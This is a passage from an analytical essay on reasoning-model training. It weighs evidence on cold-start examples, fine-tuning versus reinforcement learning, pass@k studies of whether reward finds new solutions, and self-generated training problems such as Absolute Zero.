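The cold-start examples were a poor sample of human reasoning because they were largely R1-Zero's own solutions, rewritten in a different style. DeepSeek also preferred examples that start by understanding the problem, then reflect and check, steps it says human solutions leave out. R1 is therefore weak evidence of how training on ordinary textbook solutions would have affected a model. The rewriting may still have lost something, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

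The two models also had different limits on answer length. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit late in training, which raised its accuracy, but kept the lower limit of 32,768 tokens for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. This could explain much of Dev2's shortfall on long contest problems, even if the examples did no harm. Dev2 was also the first version trained with the language reward, which DeepSeek found slightly lowers performance.

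R1's success at programming may owe more to extra practice than to any particular style of reasoning. The cold-start data drew on thousands of programming contest problems, and the later fine-tuning added software engineering data. DeepSeek would have had to change one thing at a time to separate the effects of practice and reasoning style, but it was trying to build a useful product.

### Whether examples are needed for breadth

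In January 2025 the nonprofit ARC Prize tested both models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports scores of 14% for R1-Zero and 15.8% for R1. R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle and R1 about 6,000. The testers found almost no incoherence in R1-Zero's reasoning on these puzzles, although DeepSeek had described its reasoning as hard to read.

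ARC Prize concludes that models don't need worked examples to reason accurately and legibly where answers are easy to verify, but do need them to reason across a wider range of fields. The near-tie between the two models is reasonable evidence for the first claim, but it can't support the second because the test has only one kind of puzzle.

DeepSeek's own scores are better evidence about breadth. R1-Zero followed instructions on only 46.6% of IF-Eval's prompts, while Dev1, which had seen examples but had no reinforcement learning, scored 71.7%. But R1-Zero had practised only on reasoning questions with checkable answers, so its narrowness may come as much from those questions as from the lack of examples. The largest improvement on AlpacaEval, from 62.1% to 87.6%, came in the last round of reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness. Examples were clearly an easy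 way to broaden the model, but they may not be the only way if developers can build rewards for other fields.

### OpenAI's experience with learned strategies

OpenAI reached a view like DeepSeek's some months earlier. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively. According to *o1*, a video from the YouTube channel AI Explained a few days later, training on thousands of human step-by-step solutions works but scales poorly, and OpenAI had found it better to train on chains of thought that the model generated itself. OpenAI published no measurements with this claim, so outsiders can't tell how good the human solutions were or whether the model had seen any before reinforcement learning began.

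In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, two of the researchers described what changed their minds. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, partly by building special-purpose systems. A model trained by the new method then outscored all of them. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach, which Lightman had doubted a next-token predictor would ever do. Brown gave a similar account, quoted in *o1 a technical primer*. He said the team had been planning how to make the model do such things, and "it's just figuring [it] out on its own".

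Yet Brown doesn't treat human data as a handicap. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says that learning from human games got AlphaGo "off the ground". He also thinks that researchers overlooked the power of training on huge amounts of text partly because they preferred learning from scratch, which they saw as purer.

OpenAI later compared learned strategies with designed ones in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, it gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and called the result o1-ioi. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

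1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately.
2. Sample 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Have the model write 256 random test inputs, and group the programs whose outputs match on all of them.
4. Rank the groups, using a learned scoring function and the test results.
5. Submit up to 50 programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

The later model o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning and used none of this machinery. During training it developed its own way of checking its work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, simpler but slower program and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

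| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the designed selection | 1807 | 156 (average for random choices) |
| o1-ioi with the designed selection | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600. The model o1-ioi reached that level, with 362.14 points, only when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

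The result supports Sutton's view that general methods eventually beat hand-built ones. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the engineers gave o1-ioi a procedure for using its attempts, not a set of worked solutions. OpenAI also trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version that took the IOI test was trained on more recent data, so the designed procedure may explain little of the gap. The same procedure might even have raised o3's score. o3's trick of testing a fast program against a slow one was already common among competitive programmers, and o3 could have learned it during pretraining.

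Developers still use examples and designed procedures. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system for IOI 2026 that combines fine-tuning on model-generated reasoning, reinforcement learning, and GenCorrect, a designed process for refining answers.

### Two controlled studies with opposite results

Smaller experiments can come closer to the clean test. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, a base model with 24 billion parameters, on a general collection of questions and answers, saving copies along the way. It then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and recorded each copy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks within 100 rounds.

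| Fine-tuning steps before reinforcement learning | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 | 92.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 93.0 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 90.3 | 2.1 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 2.1 |

More fine-tuning led to a worse final result, especially on hard problems. Accuracy on grade-school problems fell by about 4 points, while AIME accuracy fell from 16.7% to 2.1%.

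A related experiment suggests why. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on about 15,000 short worked solutions in mathematics, the type of example that DeepSeek criticises. This gave the model a head start, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the model without fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the model without fine-tuning went from checking its work or backtracking in almost none of its answers to doing so in about half. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, these habits peaked at a lower level, and with 500 steps, checking became rarer late in training. This is the best direct evidence for premise 2.

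Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that examples helped. They fine-tuned two small models on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with 500 steps of GRPO. They compared the results with those of newer methods in which a model learns from examples and from reward in the same run.

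| Base model | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Best blended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

Earlier papers had reported that blended methods were better. Limozin and colleagues traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious one discarded all but the first part of each batch of examples, so models learned less from fine-tuning than they should have. Fixing both bugs raised the score of the fine-tuned Qwen model from 48.3 to 54.0 on a slightly different set of tests.

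The benefit was largest for Llama, which had seen little mathematics in pretraining. After fine-tuning, it began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%. Under the blended methods, it started near zero and improved slowly, because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from. The main comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning alone, so it can't show that the examples raised the limit on what reinforcement learning could achieve. It does show that reinforcement learning still added 5 points for one model and 10 for the other after extensive imitation.

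The software bugs are unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree. *SimpleRL-Zoo* did its general fine-tuning with LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected programs, so the bugs may have made its fine-tuned models somewhat worse. But the serious bug makes a model learn less from its examples, which wouldn't obviously explain why more fine-tuning did more harm.

### Which examples narrow the search

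How much reinforcement learning helps depends heavily on the kind of example a model is trained on first. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on either short or long chains of thought and then applied the same reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning added more than 3 points after long examples and almost nothing after short ones. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used short solutions, and Limozin and colleagues used long ones from a model that checks its work, so their results fit this pattern.

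Imitating long examples can widen the range of approaches a model takes. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) sampled 256 answers per problem from small models and grouped similar ones to count each model's distinct approaches. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples increased the number of distinct correct approaches, while reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct wrong ones.

The strength of the base model also matters. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning as "conditional rather than universal". One study it cites found that fine-tuning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when the model is already strong. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the two methods on models that reason about images and found a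 similar pattern. Fine-tuning did better with weaker models, and with 2,000 samples it matched reinforcement learning with 20,000. Reinforcement learning gained more from larger models and richer data.

This pattern is a problem for critics of premise 2, because superintelligence would presumably start from a very strong base model. If examples help only models that can't yet find good solutions themselves, they could become useless or harmful as base models improve. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) is a small case of this. Its models, trained on visual jigsaw puzzles, quickly learned to earn reward without any examples, and fine-tuning them on examples first reduced what reinforcement learning achieved.

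Researchers have also begun looking for ways to reduce this narrowing. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) modifies fine-tuning to keep more of the model's original variety. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, average accuracy was 58.7% with this method and 53.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 39.2% compared with 32.1%. *PriFT* (2026) reports that a rival method made a model better straight after fine-tuning but left it with fewer lines of reasoning to try, so it gained less from reinforcement learning. Both results confirm that fine-tuning can narrow a model's search and show that developers can limit the damage without giving up examples.

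### Permanent, temporary or absent?

How long the narrowing lasts depends on how rare it makes the better strategy. Suppose that a useful strategy would normally turn up in one answer in a thousand, or about 5,300 times in a run as long as R1-Zero's. If fine-tuning made it a thousand times rarer, it would still turn up about five times, and GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. If fine-tuning made it 100,000 times rarer, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing it even once. The model would then probably never learn it in a run of that length, although a run a hundred times longer would again produce about five cases. (This assumes that the strategy could help with any of the questions and that its probability stays the same until it first succeeds.)

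The longer training runs suggest that the effects of a poor start fade. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to small models that had been fine-tuned on different sets of examples. Some of their AIME 2024 scores were far apart at first, but the gaps became much smaller during training. Reinforcement learning can also help after heavy imitation. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral fine-tuned its Mistral Medium 3 model on about 1.3 million answers from DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning then added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and brought the model level with R1 in mathematics and programming. Neither experiment included a model with no fine-tuning, so they can't rule out a limit that all the fine-tuned models shared.

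On this evidence, long and varied examples that include checking restrict a model only temporarily or not at all. Short solutions do restrict a model, and nobody has shown that the effect goes away. *SimpleRL-Zoo* stopped after 100 rounds, which is too few to tell a permanent limit from a slow recovery. But developers can easily avoid this harm by fine-tuning only briefly. In that study, ten steps of fine-tuning lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average, and Yu and colleagues cite other work in which models taken from early in fine-tuning were better starting points for reinforcement learning. The strong form of premise 2, that examples permanently prevent a model from finding strategies that superintelligence needs, has no good experimental support.

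DeepSeek's position still has important support, because the long examples that worked so well in these studies came mostly from R1 or models like it, and R1 had learned from R1-Zero's solutions. People rarely write down their false starts, so the best examples available were products of reinforcement learning. Human-written examples that were as long and as open about false starts might work just as well, but testing this would mean paying many experts to record everything they try on hard problems.

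## Does reinforcement learning find new strategies or select existing ones?

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's score by teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Premise 3, that reward alone leads a model to better strategies, including some that people did not supply, matters much more if the model learns something new. R1-Zero's higher contest scores don't settle which happened, because they measure accuracy on a single attempt, and its base model might have solved the same problems if given a thousand attempts.

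### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%. The score on a benchmark is the average estimate over its problems.

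Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%. If reinforcement learning makes the model always solve one problem and never solve the other, it scores 50% on both measures. The trained model does ten times better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model scores higher with 14 or more.

### Base models that catch up

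This happens in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and from Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested programming and questions about images, starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

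The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 with one attempt but fell behind with many.

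The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its base model solved all of those and four more. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its scores on 821 olympiad-level problems that they had kept out of training.

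| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the loss came late in training. Three of the six training algorithms compared matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six beat it on the easier MATH-500. Base models don't always outperform trained ones at large k, but longer training clearly reduced the number of problems this model could solve.

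Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of six problems from the base model and four of six from the trained one. The sample is small, and the programming results are stronger evidence because a wrong program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck.

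The same study found that distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning more directly by training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning on worked solutions matched or raised the base model's score on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning led 41% to 36% with one attempt but trailed 55% to 67% with 256.

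This is a problem for proponents of self-evolution, because imitation added new solutions, while reinforcement learning mostly made the model favor solutions it could already produce. They can answer that R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the distilled model may have copied solutions R1 discovered that way. But R1 started from a much larger base model, which may already have been able to solve those problems.

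### Longer runs and harder problems

These runs were short, and reward may need more time to produce something new. In 2025 NVIDIA tested this with ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). It ran thousands of training steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, periodically replacing the reference model as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says ProRL showed that more steps "could expand the reasoning boundaries of LLMs".

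Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, checked this problem by problem. They gave the starting model and the trained model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 problems. The first version of ProRL solved 36 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 163 that the starting model had solved. The second version gained 48 and lost 175. If the models were equally capable, sampling luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain these gaps. Losses also outnumbered gains for the six other trained models in the study, though some of those differences were small.

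Most of the gains were outside mathematics, which accounted for only 9 of the second version's 48 new problems. The first version still led at the largest number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle: finding the rule that transforms a row of cells, planning how to move boxes, and colouring a network of 20 points so that no linked points match. More often, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On one hard colouring task, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

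The more recent *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite balance of gains and losses, but it used worked examples as well as reward. Its method repeated three steps for three rounds.

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, and the program sorts the problems by how long the first success took.
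2. A teacher model writes solutions to 10 problems that the model rarely solves and 10 that it just failed to solve. The model fine-tunes on these solutions.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that it can already solve sometimes.

Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed on 538 problems in total, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The study's totals imply that the trained models also failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

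| Trained model | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, second version | 48 | 175 |
| Curriculum, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53 | 5 |
| Curriculum, Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 4 |
| Curriculum, Qwen3-8B | 29 | 2 |
| Curriculum, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 21 |
| Curriculum, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 39 | 6 |

Because training used the teacher's solutions, this isn't evidence for reward alone. If anything, it supports the mixed route that premise 2 would have to rule out, since a few examples gave reinforcement learning something to build on. The starting scores are also strangely low. The DeepSeek model in the last row got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although Guo and colleagues report 55.5% for an older distilled model of about the same size. Some starting models may have run out of space or formatted their answers badly, and part of the improvement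 may come from fixing those problems.

### How training can lose a solution

Rewarding correct answers could make a model forget how to produce one. Mroueh's proof rules this out only for an idealised version of GRPO. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how this can happen when the model makes only a few attempts at a time.

Suppose a model's answers to a problem fall into two families, one correct and one wrong, and the correct family has probability w. If training could average over every possible answer, with a penalty for drifting from the base model, the new probability would be

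w × eᵝ / (w × eᵝ + 1 − w)

where β is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. This is larger than w whenever w and β are above zero, so the rare solution would become more common. But real training works from a small group of answers, and a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − w)ᴳ.

| Chance that one answer is correct | All wrong in a group of 8 | All wrong in a group of 16 | All wrong in a group of 512 |
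|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 97% | 36% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | almost never |

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong, but training on other problems still changes the parameters it uses for every problem. If training on easier problems makes it use its most common opening more often, a less common opening becomes rarer on all problems, including the one that needs it. The rare solution can then disappear before the model has ever received a reward for it.

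R1-Zero's training had this difficulty too. If its 5.3 million answers were spread evenly over the roughly 65,000 mathematics, science and programming questions that DeepSeek lists, it made about 80 attempts at each. A solution that the base model found only once in several thousand attempts at a question would probably not have appeared among those 80.

Zhou proposes protecting such problems. The program samples eight answers from the base model and, if none is correct, replaces the reward for that problem with a penalty for drifting from the base model. In Zhou's experiments this raised pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%, but the results need independent confirmation. Zhou reports 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solves but only 201 among all problems, which seems inconsistent. Several of the paper's scores are also identical to those of Yue and colleagues, so it shouldn't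 count as a second demonstration that training loses solutions.

Training with more sampled answers per question gives better evidence for the mechanism. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 answers per question, its average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512, it reached 62.85 after only 134 more steps, and programming and puzzle scores also rose more than they did with 16. The gains are small, but they would be expected if the model had stalled partly because its rare correct answers seldom appeared in the samples used for training.

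### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's case that R1-Zero developed new strategies relies partly on the model's habit of stopping to reconsider. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", which they compiled from lists made by three people. The number of these words in R1-Zero's answers rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

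The counts show that training changed the model's behaviour, but they are a rough measure of reflection. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and longer answers contain more of every word. Use of "wait" also rose sharply at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which may explain some of the increase.

Base models also reflect without being rewarded for it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found this in R1-Zero's own base model, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gandhi and colleagues (2025) for evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work.

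Yue and colleagues give an example in which the base model Qwen2.5-7B answered an AIME question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The model got a negative number, rejected it as impossible, and started again. It then reached the equation 900 = 1924, identified another error, and tried a third approach, which gave the correct answer, 73.

The researchers picked this answer by hand from 2,048 attempts, so such behaviour may be rare. The solution also contains two errors in its last calculation. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The base model could notice an absurd result, but it reached the right answer partly by luck, because these two errors cancel out.

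DeepSeek anticipated the objection that its base model had learned reflection from other reasoning models' answers on the web. It ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, the resulting Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero averaged 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, which came out after the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

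This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model that has never seen o1-style reasoning. It doesn't show that the strategies were new to the model, because people wrote about checking and correcting their work long before o1. The reported scores are also averages rather than pass@k, and the comparison leaves out the base model. In the same document, Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of two other small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their answers got longer, they became repetitive rather than more accurate. How much reinforcement learning helps depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

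### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which of a trained model's choices make it better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without fine-tuning it first, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised accuracy with one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the two models write answers together:

1. Both models read the question and the answer so far.
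2. The program finds each model's most probable next token.
3. If the two tokens differ, the program uses the trained model's token.
4. If they agree, the program samples the next token from the base model.

The base and trained models' tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, a gain equal to 90.5% of the full improvement from training. The researchers also tested simpler changes to the base model.

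| How the model writes its answer | pass@1 | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 100% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at certain points | 4.5 | made it worse |

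The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright, I have this problem", and starting the base model's answer with just "Alright" gives over a third of the improvement from training. Since the word contains no mathematics, it presumably steers the base model towards a careful kind of answer it could already write. This supports the view that reinforcement learning selects existing behaviour.

The later choices matter more, and they are hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write it at points that seemed suitable more than halved its accuracy. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, Zhang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording and only 2.6% were openings or signs of reflection. The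 trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, along with many less visible preferences.

The researchers also tested whether training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by drawing whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. It raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points for three base models on the easier MATH-500. It didn't consistently improve accuracy on AIME, partly because more of the answers were repetitive or never reached a conclusion. This suggests that training does more than make the base model's likely answers more likely, at least on hard problems.

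The 4% figure understates the change. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 borrowed tokens on average. The base model continues from text that includes these tokens, and the answers grew to nearly twice their normal length.

Combining the models also avoided much of the usual loss at large k. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing each whole answer from one model or the other, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256, because its answers had also become less varied. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't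 show the trained model had found any line of reasoning the base model could never produce.

### When a new skill appears

Researchers can't tell whether an ordinary base model's solution is new, because they don't know everything in the model's pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

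On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of which problems the model trained on, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, the result depended on the training problems. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed even with 128 attempts. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect.

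They also varied how much of the pretraining data involved a given setting, such as a zoo or a school. When simple problems in that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems there.

According to this study, reward produces new ability when pretraining has supplied the basic steps but not long combinations of them, and when the practice problems are just within the model's reach. Contest mathematics is unlikely to show such gains because pretraining already covers it well. ProRL's gains fit this explanation, since they came mostly from puzzles rather than mathematics. The main limitations are that the models were tiny and that the new skill was chaining more of the same operations, which didn't require the models to invent any.

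### What should count as new?

If "new" means that a solution had zero probability before training, neither reinforcement learning nor any other kind of training can find anything new. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it also gives every finite text a nonzero probability, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. Even a network with random weights gives some probability to every proof. AlphaGo Zero's discoveries wouldn't count as new either, because its untrained network gave some probability to every legal move.

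Wu and colleagues suggest the more useful standard of whether a model's chance of success exceeds some small threshold. The number of attempts determines how small a chance researchers can detect. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

| A solution is new if the base model | Does reinforcement learning find new solutions? |
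|---|---|
| gave it zero probability | No, by definition |
| didn't find it in hundreds or thousands of attempts | Sometimes, mainly on tasks that pretraining covered thinly, and ordinary training often loses more than it gains |
| seldom found it in one attempt | Yes, routinely |

Steps the base model can already take can add up to a solution that is new in the second sense. Suppose a hard problem requires 20 good choices in a row, and a base model makes each one 30% of the time. It will succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to find the solution by sampling. If training raises each chance to 90%, the model will succeed 12% of the time. It could get there by practising only on easier problems. A problem that requires just three of the choices would produce at least one success in 35% of groups of 16 attempts, and reward could strengthen those choices.

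A base model that solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts is useful if a verifier can pick out the correct answer, but nearly useless if a person has to read all 8,000. For many purposes, making a rare solution common is therefore as valuable as finding a new one.

Premise 3 is partly right if judged by practical reach. Reward can take a model beyond what its base model could realistically do, but in these experiments it did so by building on skills from pretraining. That fits the narrow claim, which allows pretraining, much better than the broad one. The studies also leave part of the premise untested, because pass@k measures only whether a model solved a problem, not how. If a model began solving the same contest problems by a method no person had used, its score would not change.

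## Can a model also make its own problems and judge its own answers?

R1-Zero wrote its own chains of thought, but DeepSeek supplied every question it practised on, each with an answer or a set of tests. Few fields have tens of thousands of hard questions with reliable answers, and an improving model eventually finds any fixed set too easy. These limits are a problem for premise 4, that developers can extend self-evolution to every field superintelligence needs. Since 2025 researchers have tried to solve this problem by having models write the questions, judge the answers, or both.

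### Problems that a computer can mark

Absolute Zero trains a model on programming problems because running a program gives the right answer without anyone having to know it in advance. Zhao and colleagues use three types of problem. Suppose a program reverses a list and then drops the first item.

- Deduction gives the program and an input, and asks for the output. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is [2, 1].
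- Abduction gives the program and an output, and asks for an input. Any three-item list that begins 1, 2 produces [2, 1], so Python runs the program on the model's answer instead of comparing it with a stored one.
- Induction gives a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and asks for the program. The model sees half the pairs, and Python uses the rest as a test.

One model both writes and solves the problems. For deduction and abduction, the loop works like this:

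1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input, under an instruction to make them different.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise the output completes the problem.
3. The model makes several attempts at the problem, and the program records the share that succeed, r.
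4. For writing the problem, the model earns 1 − r, or nothing if r is 0 or 1.
5. For solving it, the model earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.
6. A single update trains the model on both jobs.

The reward in step 4 rules out problems that are trivial or impossible for the current model. Among the rest, harder problems get a higher reward. A problem the model solves one time in eight gets 0.875, and one it solves half the time gets 0.5.

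Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-curated problems, with an average score of 50.4 compared with 48.6. But the two models compared were trained from different starting models. The table groups some of the results by starting model.

| Training | Human-curated problems | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
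| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, no further training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Starting from the general model, Absolute Zero did about as well as training on 8,500 human-curated problems and slightly worse than training on 57,000. Starting from the coding model, it easily beat AceCoder, with most of the lead in mathematics, which AceCoder hadn't practised. On a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 19.2, compared with 20.5 for training on human-curated mathematics problems. Self-made problems were roughly as useful as human ones in these small models. The 15-point gain in mathematics is more surprising, because Absolute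 Zero never practised on a mathematics benchmark or anything like one.

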